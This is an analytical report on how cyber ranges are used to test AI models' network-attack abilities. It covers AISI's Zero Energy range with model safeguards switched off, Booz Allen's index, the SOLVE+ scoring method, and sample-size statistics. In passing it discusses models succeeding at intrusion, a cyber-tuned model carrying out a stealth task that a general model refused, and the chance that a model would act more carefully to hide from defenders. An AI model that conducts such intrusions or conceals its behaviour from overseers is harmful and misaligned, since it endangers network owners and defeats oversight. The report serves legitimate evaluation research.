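The next table fills in the label as far as an outsider can. "Not published" means the press accounts of the test don't include the information. An assessor with AISI's longer technical report, or better still with access to the range, could probably complete some of these lines.

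| Scheme | Item | Entry for Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| CSF | Authentication (PR.AA-03) | Probably achieved: single sign-on; multi-factor authentication not published |
| CSF | Protection of data in transit (PR.DS-02) | At least partly: internal traffic signed or encrypted |
| CSF | Maintenance of software (PR.PS-02) | Partly: patches from before September 2026 |
| CSF | Log records (PR.PS-04) | Not published |
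| CSF | Protection of networks (PR.IR-01) | Partly: three forests, but a router fault exposed internal services |
| CSF | Monitoring (DE.CM-09) | Partly: automated endpoint protection; no SOC |
| CSF | Containment (RS.MI-01) | No responder; automatic containment not published |
| CIS, IG1 | Monthly updates of operating systems | Not met |
| CIS, IG1 | Multi-factor authentication for administrators | Not published |
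| CIS, IG1 | Backups | Not published |
| CIS, IG2 | Central logs | Not published |
| CIS, IG2 | Traffic filtering between parts of the network | Not met, because of the router fault |
| CIS, IG3 | Separate machines for administrative work | Present |
| CIS, IG3 | Software that blocks intrusions | Endpoint protection present; blocking settings not published |
| Detection coverage | Set of techniques tested | Not published |
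| Detection coverage | Share that raised an alert | Not published |
| Response | Who responds | Nobody |
| Response | Time to first alert | Not published |
| Response | Time to contain | None; nobody could contain the attack |
| Response | Effect of an alert on the run | Not published |

Eleven of the 20 lines are at least partly missing. An outsider can mark the administrators' workstation as present but not as verified, because the press accounts don't describe tests of individual safeguards. The traffic entry is also less certain than it looks, because "signed or encrypted" doesn't show which protection each connection had. Signing lets a computer detect altered messages, while encryption also hides their content.

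The detection lines are the most serious gap because the range had endpoint protection, which may have raised alerts in all 23 successful runs or in none. The difference would matter a lot to a company that runs the same software and has someone to read its alerts.

### How each deviation moves the label

What counts as a deviation depends on what the label implies. A reader could reasonably assume that a "hardened" range has current patches and a working security team, so Zero Energy has at least five deviations under that label.

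| Deviation | Line it changes | Without the deviation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SOC | Response | A named team, with times to detect and contain | Nobody |
| Credential Guard off | Essential Eight, administrator privileges | Could have all four Windows protections in Level Three | Lacks at least two of them |
| Older patches | CIS monthly updates | Met | Not met |
| No cloud identity | Scope | On-premises and cloud logins | On-premises logins only |
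| Router fault | Network protection; starting position | No direct access to protected internal services | Direct access to them, still without a login |

The missing SOC probably matters most. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, so a team that needed 15 hours to detect and contain an attacker would have been too late in almost half of the runs. A team that needed five hours could in principle have stopped all 12 runs, though even that is much slower than the successful AI defender on the military range, which needed 48 minutes. These estimates assume that the team notices the attack at all, and that the model wouldn't behave more carefully if it had a reason to hide.

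Credential Guard is a Windows feature that keeps stored logins in a protected part of memory. AISI turned it off, along with the wider protections called virtualization-based security, because they didn't work well with nested virtualization (virtual machines running inside other virtual machines). The goal on Zero Energy was an administrator's stored password, so this change seems worryingly relevant to what the range tests. It may still have made little difference, since Credential Guard doesn't protect Active Directory's own database. Evaluators who build similar Windows ranges may well have the same problem, so the setting deserves its own line in their labels.

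AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on November 10–13, according to Diario TI, when the range's patches were at least ten weeks old. That misses the monthly deadline in the CIS Controls and the Essential Eight's one-month deadline for internal servers. Evaluators have a good reason to freeze a range's patches, because models tested in different months then face the same network. The old patches helped the models only if the models used a flaw that a later update fixes. AISI reports that the models did original research, which is weak evidence that they didn't need such a flaw.

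An assessor should record the absence of cloud identity under scope, not as a failed safeguard. A cloud provider that checks logins can add protection, such as by blocking suspicious ones, but it also gives attackers another system to target. A test without it therefore can't show whether a network with cloud identity would have been easier or harder for the models.

The router fault is the only one of the five that AISI's builders clearly didn't know about. According to Diario TI, AISI's review missed it. A review of the architecture was unlikely to find a mistake in how one running device behaved. Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that the models "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise". Security testers use "assumed compromise" for an exercise that begins as if an intruder had already got in. The result is therefore evidence about what the models can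 do from inside a network, but it doesn't show that they could have broken through the outer machines first.

The fault probably can't explain why the newer models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, because Sol presumably had the same advantage. But it could have turned a moderate success rate into a perfect one. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. Comparing them would show how much protection the outer layer provides.

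An evaluator could test the effect of the patches the same way, by updating the machines, changing nothing else, and running the model again. At the median cost, ten more attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $1,700, although failed attempts might run longer and cost more. That is a small expense compared with five months of building, and the attempts would be much more informative than arguing about which deviation mattered.

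### The NCSC's reading

Peter Haigh of the NCSC called the result a significant step up but warned against reading it as proof about every hardened organization or about evading a capable security team.

Both limits follow from MITRE's framework. A claim about any hardened organization covers far more kinds of network than one small, on-premises example, and Bodeau and colleagues hold that no such claim can apply universally. A claim about evading a security team requires a test with defenders, and Zero Energy had none. The test therefore can't show that the models would have evaded a security team, or that a team would have stopped them. According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks these attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

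The test supports the narrower claim that, with their safeguards off, the two Astra models can take over a small, carefully configured, unmonitored Windows network once they can reach its internal services. That is a serious concern for a company that keeps its logins on its own servers and has no one to read alerts at night, but for a company with cloud identity and a good SOC, the result is mostly a warning about the models' general skill.

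Another reason to date the label is that how closely the tested attackers match real ones will change even if the range doesn't. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but noted that real attackers face safeguards and monitoring, still have to get into the network, and then have to avoid or outpace its defenders. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to reach comparable ability during 2027. Safeguards would then be a much smaller obstacle, and the same test would represent more of the attackers that companies face.

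Haigh's advice to organizations also shows how much the word "hardened" left out. He recommends continuous monitoring for signs of compromise, and plans to isolate and recover affected systems. Zero Energy had no team to do either. He also recommends protecting administrator accounts, which Zero Energy put considerable effort into. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he added that none of this advice is new, and that the tools, standards and frameworks to protect the UK "already exist".

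### A short profile

An evaluator could publish the main facts about Zero Energy in a few lines:

- Scope: small Windows network in three Active Directory forests, fully on-premises, internet off. The goal was one administrator's stored password.
- Prevention: single sign-on, a dedicated administrator workstation, signed or encrypted internal traffic. Credential Guard was off.
- Detection: automated endpoint protection; alert coverage not published.
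- Response: nobody.
- Starting position: one machine with network access and no logins. A router fault also gave it unintended access to internal services.
- Dates: GPT-6.2 Astra tested November 10–13, 2026; patches from before September 2026.

If this profile is the label, most of the five deviations become ordinary entries, and only the router fault remains a difference between the design and the network the models attacked.

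The same format works for The Last Ones, which AISI built with a planted path and without defensive tooling:

| Range | Prevention | Detection | Response | Starting position | Planted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Strong administrator and login controls; old patches | Endpoint protection; coverage not published | Nobody | Network access, including internal services; no logins | No |
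| The Last Ones | Vulnerable by design | No defensive tooling | Nobody | Network access | Yes, 32 steps |

A single maturity level would hide the difference between these two ranges. Neither completes IG1. Under the Essential Eight, Zero Energy would get Level Zero because of its patching alone, and The Last Ones would almost certainly get Level Zero too. AISI's terms, "hardened" and "weakly defended", exaggerate the difference, since the response column is the same for both ranges.

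Short phrases are also easy to mix up. Mathur's article describes Zero Energy as "a small, weakly defended company network" with stronger security controls, but AISI had used the quoted phrase for The Last Ones. Someone who read only that article would think the models had beaten a poorly protected company, while someone who saw only the word "hardened" might think they had got past a security team. The six-line profile rules out both mistakes.

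## Do higher maturity levels go with fewer successful intrusions?

Organizations with better defenses probably suffer fewer successful intrusions, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the official figures. Most studies compare organizations that have a certificate or a safeguard with organizations that don't, so they can't show whether each level of a framework is better than the one below. They also concern human attackers, so their findings may not apply to AI attackers.

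### The Cyber Essentials insurance figures

The best-known claim is that organizations with Cyber Essentials, the UK scheme for basic protection, are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim (NCSC, 2024). Earlier figures were 60% for small and medium-sized businesses (NCSC, 2022) and 80% in the NCSC's 2023 review.

Two of these figures appeared on the same day in October 2024. The government published Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which used 80%. In a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister cited 92% and said the government could now prove the scheme works.

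The evaluation repeats the 80% figure from the NCSC's 2023 review, and it isn't the origin of the 92% figure either. It explains that the comparison used 2022 claims from two groups with the same insurance policy, and that only one group had the certificate. It doesn't give the number of policies or claims. Neither does *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (Anne W, 2024), the NCSC's account of the 92% figure. That account attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification.

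The government has little data of its own to check this against. In a written answer to Parliament, *Cybercrime* (Narayan, 2025), a minister said the government doesn't know whether certified organizations had reported incidents, and cited the 92% figure instead. In an older answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government said it doesn't hold the number of payouts either.

The free policy covers up to £25,000 and is open to UK organizations with a turnover under £20 million that certify the whole organization and opt in. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 76% of scheme users with fewer than 10 staff had taken the policy, compared with 10% of those with 250 or more. The claims figures are therefore mostly about small firms.

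Another difference is that certified firms received their insurance free, while uncertified firms with the same policy presumably bought it. Firms that pay for cover may be expecting trouble, and they are probably more likely to remember their policy than firms that ticked a box during certification. Both effects would widen the gap in claims even if the certificate did nothing. Claims are also a poor count of intrusions because policyholders rarely claim even when they are eligible, according to a government finding reported by the insurance trade site Assured (2025).

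Without the counts, the rise from 80% to 92% isn't good evidence that the scheme has become more effective, because it could come from a difference of three claims. Suppose each group has 1,000 firms and 25 of the uncertified firms make a claim. The reduction is 80% if 5 certified firms claim and 92% if 2 do.

Certified firms probably claim less, because all three figures show this and even 60% is a large gap. But nobody has published the data needed to work out how much of the gap the controls cause. The figures also don't separate the basic certificate from Cyber Essentials Plus.

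### What the government's evaluation measured

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never been certified. It didn't count attacks, partly because an organization may rarely experience them and may not want to disclose them. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But the never-certified organizations were about as confident in their security, which Pye Tait considered a likely sign of overconfidence.

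The survey is more useful as evidence of how the two groups differ:

| | Current and former holders | Never certified |
|---|---|---|
| Use no other security scheme | 53% | 72% |
| Use ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security | 26% | 11% |
| Average concern about an attack, out of 10 | 5.8 | 3.7 |

Certificate holders also thought they would have adopted most of the controls anyway, with average ratings between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 for the five areas. They may be overestimating this, but if they are right, the certificate mostly shows that a firm was already careful, and much of the gap in claims would exist without the scheme.

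Insurers could reduce this bias by studying firms that first got the certificate mainly because government contracts required it, rather than because they were unusually careful. These firms make up 35% of holders, and an insurer that covered them before and after certification could compare their claims from the two periods.

### Would the controls have stopped known flaws?

*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) examined the controls more directly, though still without live attacks. The team drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 in a public catalog for the two years before 2015. They then studied four small and medium-sized firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel business. They relied on interviews and reviews of each network's design and settings because live attacks could have disrupted firms that have no separate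 systems for testing. Two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would have dealt with each vulnerability that applied.

At least one firm was open to 137 of the 200 vulnerabilities. With the controls in place:

- 95 (69%) were fully mitigated.
- 40 (29%) were partly mitigated. For 38 of these, protection depended on the manufacturer releasing a patch.
- 2 (1.5%) were not mitigated, because they came from flaws that no one could fix.

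The share of full mitigation was similar at all four firms, from 62% to 72%, and patching contributed the most.

This is reasonable evidence that the controls address the flaws they were designed for. However, the study assumes almost perfect adherence, and real firms often fall short. In ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026), a consultant says many certified organizations still patch reactively or informally. The study also leaves out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) later examined phishing and ransomware using fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an incident.

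The government's evaluation makes the result sound stronger than it is. Citing the 2015 version of the research, it states that the controls stop up to 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities. That figure appears to count partial mitigation as success, since 135 of 137 is 98.5%. The evaluation also implies that the 2019 study assessed 20 firms, but the study assessed four and used a survey answered by 20 to check that those four were typical.

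An attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws, so even the 69% isn't the chance of stopping an attack. Neither are the percentages from CIS's Community Defense Model.

### Insurers' studies

Insurance companies and brokers can compare individual safeguards because they hold both security questionnaires and claims. A 2023 study by the broker Marsh McLennan found that clients that used automated tools to apply secure settings to their machines were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. Clients that used multi-factor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely to have one than those that didn't.

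The high score for secure settings supports the emphasis on configuration in the CIS Controls. But a firm that automates its settings probably does many other things well, so the factor of six can't be credited to that safeguard alone. Marsh McLennan also sells insurance and security advice, so it has an interest in showing that safeguards work, and outsiders can't check its claims data.

Other industry evidence is weaker. Insurance Times' *Cyber insurance claims down 20% year-on-year* reports that UK claims fell by a fifth from 2023 to 2024 and quotes an industry figure who credits better security. But claims were still about a third higher than in the three years before, and a national total doesn't show whether the firms that improved their security were the ones that stopped claiming.

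### Why more controls can go with more incidents

Some studies find the opposite of what insurers report, linking higher security spending, or even applying updates, to more compromises. Woods and Böhme reviewed the research in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021) and attribute such results to simple comparisons that leave out how exposed an organization is and how many attackers it faces.

Business size is an obvious example. Cyber Essentials had certified 31% of the UK's large private businesses but only 0.2% of those with fewer than 10 staff, according to figures in Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation. Large businesses are also more likely to report a breach or attack. According to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, 69% of large firms had one in a year, compared with 42% of the smallest.

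Suppose certification cuts incidents by a quarter for firms of every size. With these invented numbers, certified firms still look worse overall:

| Firms with an incident | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 of 100 (30%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| Large | 90 of 150 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| All | 120 of 250 (48%) | 400 of 950 (42%) |

Most of the certified firms here are large, and large firms have more incidents whether or not they are certified. Looking only at the bottom row would therefore make certification seem harmful.

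Monitoring causes a different problem, because firms that monitor more closely detect more of their intrusions. Suppose 20 of 100 monitored firms are broken into and 18 notice, while 30 of 100 unmonitored firms are broken into and 12 notice. A survey would show more intrusions among the monitored firms, even though fewer of them were broken into. Firm size complicates the comparison further, because large firms are more likely to monitor. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2023* (2023) found that 72% of large businesses used monitoring tools, compared with 30% of all businesses.

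Questionnaire answers can also be wrong. One large company told Pye Tait Consulting that it learned through Cyber Essentials that 500 to 600 of its machines were near the end of their supported life. Before that, it might honestly have answered that its software was up to date. Mistakes like this usually make a safeguard look less useful than it is, because some of the firms that report having it actually lack it.

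Woods and Böhme found that when studies account for threat and exposure, the level of security does help explain which organizations get compromised, especially if researchers measure it in several ways instead of one. This is probably the best reason to believe that better defenses work in practice. The benefit of using several measures is also a reason to distrust any single grade.

### Does this carry over to AI attackers?

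Recent UK incidents suggest that some existing defenses should still help against AI attackers, provided those attackers use the same openings as before. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), a summary of the NCSC's latest annual review, the AI use that the agency saw in real attacks enabled no new class of attack and mostly made known methods faster and easier to repeat. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote services.

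But that review covers the year to August 31, 2026, so it provides little evidence about attackers with models like GPT-6 Astra. NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) is also fairly cautious, recommending the fundamentals as the best way to repel "many of the commodity attacks" of today.

There is good reason to expect a weaker effect on a cyber range than among real firms. Criminals who can choose among thousands of firms will often skip one that takes extra work, so some of the drop in insurance claims may come from attackers choosing other targets. An agent on a range has only one target and can use its whole token budget on it, so a safeguard that deters most criminals might only delay the agent by an hour. If AI makes it easy for criminals to persist too, real firms will also get less protection from this deterrence.

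The insurance figures also cover a different part of the attack than AISI's ranges do. Cyber Essentials mainly aims to stop attackers on the internet from getting into a network, and the four routes above are all ways of getting in. On AISI's ranges, the agent starts with network access, so many of the safeguards behind the lower claims are never tested.

The 2019 study by Such and colleagues also sampled only published flaws, whereas GPT-6 Astra can find new ones. Restricted accounts and separate network zones may still limit the damage from new flaws, but patching, the most useful control in the study, would help less against them.

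### One range, several levels

An evaluator could measure all this by rebuilding one range at several levels and running the same model on each. The CIS safeguards that are testable on a range would work well as the levels:

| Version | Hardening | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known flaws and shared passwords | Nobody |
| 2 | All applicable, testable IG1 safeguards | Nobody |
| 3 | As version 2, plus preventive safeguards from IG2 and IG3 | Nobody |
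| 4 | As version 1 | Scripted defender |
| 5 | As version 2 | Scripted defender |
| 6 | As version 3 | Scripted defender |

All six versions would have the same alerting, so the first three would differ from the last three only in whether anything acts on the alerts. The layout, goal, starting position, model, scaffold and token budget would also stay the same. The evaluator would mix up the order of the versions so that a fault in the test equipment didn't affect only one of them.

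Ten runs per version would be too few. If the model succeeded 8 times out of 10 on one version and 5 out of 10 on another, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a third of the time. An evaluator would need roughly 40 runs per version, or 240 in total, to have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 50%. Those 240 runs would cost about $40,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, though failed runs might cost more.

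More runs wouldn't remove the risk of a mistake in building the versions. A fault like the misconfigured router on Zero Energy could make version 3 easier than version 2, and 40 runs would only measure the effect of that fault more precisely. Ideally, separate teams would build each version two or three times. The evaluator should also include a weaker model, because if a model succeeds every time, its results can distinguish the versions only by time and cost.

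If the model's success rate fell steadily from version 1 to version 3, a higher CIS group would indicate more resistance to that model. If the rate hardly fell until the defender was switched on, a high hardening level would be a poor indicator of resistance to AI, even if it prevents many insurance claims.

None of the main published AI evaluations has done this, but a few have done part of it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared the same networks with and without AI defenders, but they didn't vary the hardening. Anthropic's external testers varied the hardening, but of a sandbox rather than a network. The Last Ones and Zero Energy differ in layout and goal as well as in defenses, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the defenses.

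AISI may be closest to being able to run the full experiment. It already has a hardened range, and removing safeguards from Zero Energy one group at a time would take far less work than building the range did.

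## Does a shared label make results from different labs comparable?

A shared label isn't enough to make results from different labs comparable. It means that two ranges had similar defenses, but a model's success also depends on the rest of the range, the software around the model and how each lab counts successes.

### What can differ behind the same label

Suppose two laboratories test the same model on ranges with identical safeguards, identical alert coverage and nobody responding to alerts. Their tests could still differ like this:

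| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 12 machines | 60 machines, most of them irrelevant to the goal |
| Planted path | Yes, 6 steps | None |
| Starting position | An employee's login | A network connection |
| Agent software | Security tools and a record of past steps | A command line |
| Token budget | 100 million | 5 million |
| Model's safeguards | Off | On |
| Definition of success | At least one of 10 attempts reaches the goal | Share of attempts that reach the goal |

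Every row favors Laboratory A, so it could easily report a break-in while Laboratory B reports 0%. A profile like the one for Zero Energy would show some of these differences, but it has no line for the agent software, the token budget or the model's safeguards.

Several studies show how large the effects can be. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on eight ranges with 156 internal machines in total. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks when given only the address of its entry point, and 46.3% when also given the network's layout and hints about specific weaknesses. The machines and their defenses were the same in both cases. Results also varied widely between ranges; the best agents took over nearly everything on some and never got past the entry point on others. The defenses differed between ranges too, so layout can't explain all of this variation.

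The token budget matters most for models that are neither very weak nor very strong. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that, in AISI's data on The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The weakest model had stalled early, and the strongest had leveled off near the top. The paper recommends publishing performance at every budget up to the limit and comparing models only at matched budgets.

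The same test runs can produce different results under different scoring rules. GPT-5.5's 31.7% is an average over three attempts, and it rises to 43.9% if one success in three is enough. Laboratories also treat refusals differently. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs that Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue, whereas *RangeFactory* (2026), which describes a system for building cyber ranges at scale, counts refusals as failed attacks. If a model refuses 5 of 10 runs and succeeds in 3 of the others, its success rate is 60% when refusals are excluded and 30% when they count as failures.

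### Booz Allen's index

The US contractor Booz Allen has shown that agent software alone can overturn a ranking. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which initially covered 18 American and Chinese models. Half of the score is for finding flaws in compiled software, and half is for progress through an attack on a "live, defended" Active Directory network, from reconnaissance to administrator control. Each model attacked the network with and without a stolen login, using only a command line.

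Booz Allen scored the attacks from network traffic, security logs, intrusion-detection sensors and transcripts, so a model got no credit for merely claiming success. Here are some of the September results:

| Model | Software flaws | Network attack | Index | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Administrator control |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Administrator control |
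| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Administrator control |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Movement between machines |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |

Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, which adds tools and memory and helps a model recover from mistakes. With it, Sonnet "rivaled" Claude Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5, which had placed 15th.

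The article describes this as closing a gap of 67 points, which probably overstates the evidence. Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet with the harness, and to close the gap Sonnet would also have needed to improve on its zero for software flaws. Booz Allen hadn't tested Chinese or open-weight models with optimized harnesses, so nobody knows how the models would rank if they all had one. But if a model can look like one of the weakest or one of the strongest on the same network depending on its agent software, a label for that network can't make two laboratories' scores comparable unless they also use similar agent software.

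The effect may often be smaller. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models and harnesses interact, cites earlier work in which the harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40 but hardly changed the success rate. It also cites evidence that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness, which fits the Sonnet result.

Safeguards affected results on Booz Allen's network too. OpenAI's general model refused a task that called for stealth, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. In an October update that extended the index to 30 models, Booz Allen (2026) reported that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused its attack requests because the company lacked specially authorized access to them. A lab with that access could get very different scores on the same network.

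Even the meaning of "defended" is uncertain. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, found the method unclear and assumed that no security controls or active defenders were trying to stop the attacks. The network had intrusion-detection sensors, but Booz Allen describes them as a source of evidence for scoring, which doesn't establish that anything blocked an attacker. A label with a line for response would have shown whether anything was trying to stop the attacks.

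### Rating the attack instead of the network

Another way to compare ranges is to rate how hard the attack is. Irregular designed SOLVE+, now at version 0.5, for this purpose. Before testing any model, the designers divide an attack into steps and score each step on five capabilities, usually from 0 to 10:

- Vulnerability research: finding flaws in code.
- Exploit development: turning those flaws into working attacks.
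- Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance: finding and using information about the target.
- Operational security: avoiding detection.
- Social engineering: deceiving people.

The sixth capability, which combines planning, orchestration and operational diversity, gets one score for the whole attack. To make the scores less subjective, Irregular divides the six capabilities into 21 narrower ones and describes what each score means in practice.

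The five scores $c_i$ combine into a step score $s$:

$$s = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{5} e^{c_i} - 4\right)$$

Each point represents a roughly exponential increase in difficulty, so the hardest capability mostly determines the result. Suppose a step scores 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security and 0 for the other three capabilities. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 6.69 and three 1s. Subtracting 4 from their sum gives 25.78, and the natural logarithm of that is about 3.2, whereas adding the scores would give 4.9.

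The same kind of formula combines the $m$ steps of an attack, with a fifth of the planning score $P$ added at the end:

$$S = \frac{P}{5} + \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j} - (m-1)\right)$$

Irregular applied this to a ten-step scenario from MITRE that imitates the Russian espionage group APT29. The hardest step scored 3.4, but the whole scenario scored 5.4. Planning contributed 0.84 of that, and the combined difficulty of the steps contributed the rest. A score of 5.4 is in the medium band, which Irregular considers suitable for an experienced security researcher.

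Defenses affect the score mainly through operational security, because staying hidden is harder when someone is watching. If the exploit in the earlier example still scores 3.0 but strong monitoring raises operational security from 1.9 to 5.0, the step score rises from 3.2 to 5.1. Strong monitoring can be the largest factor in the score, although weak monitoring barely changes it. Hardening should also affect the score, since an attacker on a fully patched network may have to find a new flaw.

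| What a reader wants to know | SOLVE+ | Maturity label with response fields |
|---|---|---|
| How hard would a person find the attack? | Yes | No |
| Which step is hardest? | Yes | No |
| Which safeguards were running? | No | Yes |
| Did anyone respond to alerts? | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Is a company's own network similar? | No | Partly |

Like any difficulty score, a SOLVE+ total doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the defenses. Irregular acknowledges that scenarios with the same total can have very different profiles, so it publishes the scores for each step. A maturity label describes the defenses but not the difficulty of the attack, and it could be identical for a 3-step and a 30-step attack on the same network. Evaluators should therefore publish both the difficulty score and the maturity label.

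SOLVE+ also rates difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for models. Irregular's difficulty groups for FrontierCyber did not predict well which challenges the tested models solved. The scores are still expert judgments. Irregular requires peer review of them before it uses a new scenario, which should catch careless scoring but may miss assumptions that its whole team shares.

### How much can ten runs show?

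Most range results come from so few runs that the true success rate could be very different from the reported one. An exact 95% interval contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If the true rate were at the lower end, a result at least as good as the observed one would happen 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, a result at least as bad would be equally rare. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end is the solution to $p^{12} = 0.025$, about 74%.

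| Result | Where it comes from | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 74–100% |
| 3 of 10 | Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | A later version of that model, May | 26–88% |
| 0 of 5 | Invented example | 0–52% |
| 0 of 1 | Invented example | 0–98% |

Chance could easily explain the rise from 3 to 6 successes, because the two intervals overlap so much. Even a larger gap, with one laboratory reporting 3 of 10 and another 8 of 10, would have about a 7% chance of occurring between equally capable attackers on equally hard ranges.

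The most expensive tests often have the smallest samples. AISI ran three older models 15 times each on The Last Ones with up to 10 million tokens, but only five times with up to 100 million. *RangeFactory* used one run for each combination of model, range and conditions. That can be enough to estimate an average over many ranges, but it provides almost no information about any single range.

The textbook formula for error bars is a bad choice here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that it gives a zero-width interval when a model succeeds every time, as if the result were certain. In their simulations, its intervals were much too narrow for small samples. They also consider exact intervals somewhat too wide and prefer the Wilson method or a Bayesian one. Choosing between these better methods matters less than using one of them. The Wilson method gives 76–100%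 for 12 successes in 12 attempts and 11–60% for 3 in 10.

All these intervals describe repeated runs on one range. After twelve successes on Zero Energy, another 100 runs there wouldn't show what would happen on a different network with the same label. Evaluators would need to test more ranges to find that out.

### Levels are ranks

Maturity levels are ranks, and the step from Level One to Level Two may not be the same size as the step from Level Two to Level Three. The average level of the ranges a model has beaten can therefore be a misleading summary of its performance.

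Suppose one model beats a Level One range and a Level Three range, and another beats two Level Two ranges. Both average 2. If the same three levels were numbered 1, 2 and 10, the first model would average 5.5 and the second would still average 2. The attacks and the order of the levels are the same in both cases, so the gap between the averages comes from the numbering and not from the models. An evaluator should instead report the success rate at each level separately.

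Booz Allen's index has a related problem because it averages two scores with no common unit. Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 tie at 38 only because the two halves count equally. If software flaws made up a quarter of the index, Muse Spark would lead by 47 to 38. If they made up three quarters, Kimi K3 would lead by 38 to 29.

### What would make a comparison sound?

Before comparing results across two ranges, readers need to know that different assessors would give the same range the same label. Two people could label it independently and publish how often they agree. A plain percentage can mislead when nearly every safeguard passes, so they should also report Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance:

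$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of safeguards on which the assessors agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two assessors check the 21 applicable IG1 safeguards on the invented accounting firm's network. One marks 10 as passed, the other marks 11, and they agree on 18 of the 21. Agreement is 86%, chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is 0.71, which is fairly good.

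Now suppose an engineer has fixed most of the network, and each assessor passes 20 safeguards and fails one, but they fail different ones. Agreement rises to 90%, yet kappa falls to about –0.05 because they don't agree on any failure. The assessors should also list the safeguards they disagree about, since a disputed safeguard may be the agent's way in.

Ranges with the same label can still differ in layout and difficulty. Labs could measure these differences by running the same reference model on every range, with the same agent software and budget. Suppose the reference model succeeds 80% of the time on range A and 40% on range B. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on A and 2 to 3 on B, so they are six times as high on A. If a new model succeeds 60% of the time on B, its odds there are 3 to 2. Multiplying by six gives estimated odds of 9 to 1 on A, or a 90% success rate.

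Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does something similar on a larger scale. Its cyber index adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to Epoch AI's general collection and uses models tested on more than one benchmark to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 fixes the scale. If evaluators estimated the difficulty of many labeled ranges this way, they could also check whether ranges with stronger labels are harder for AI.

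The method assumes that if one attacker finds range B harder than range A, other attackers will too, but this can be badly wrong. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) compared two kinds of AI attacker on simulated networks, with 200 runs for each setup. On the CAGE-4 network, the best attacker trained by trial and error succeeded in 78.5% of runs and the best language model in 18%. On the Cyberwheel network, language models did better. Laboratories with different reference attackers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which network is easier. Using several reference models would be safer than using one, and they should resemble the models under test.

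They also need to succeed in some runs and fail in others. A human team would be a useful check, but it is expensive, and each person has only one chance to attack a range without prior knowledge of it.

The simplest solution is for every laboratory to use the same range. Liu and colleagues have made their ranges public, along with software that starts each agent, resets the network and checks which machines the agent controlled. Some of these ranges include antivirus software, decoys or a simulated defender, so they could also carry different maturity labels. But the researchers used each developer's own agent software where it existed, so even these results compare combinations of model and software rather than the models alone.

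### Should evaluators publish the full profile?

An open range, or a detailed description of a private one, may stop being a good test once it gets into a model's training data, either by accident or because a developer trained on similar networks. The model's score would then rise faster than its ability to attack unfamiliar networks. Irregular keeps its scenarios private and builds new ones from scratch. It lists contamination as a particular risk for simulations of full attacks.

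The objection is strongest for the list of failed safeguards, even though that list is more useful to readers than the total score. On a range with a planted path, the list nearly gives away the solution. For the accounting firm, publishing that the receptionist's account can open a restricted folder would do so. If a range copies a real network, the list could also help someone attack the original.

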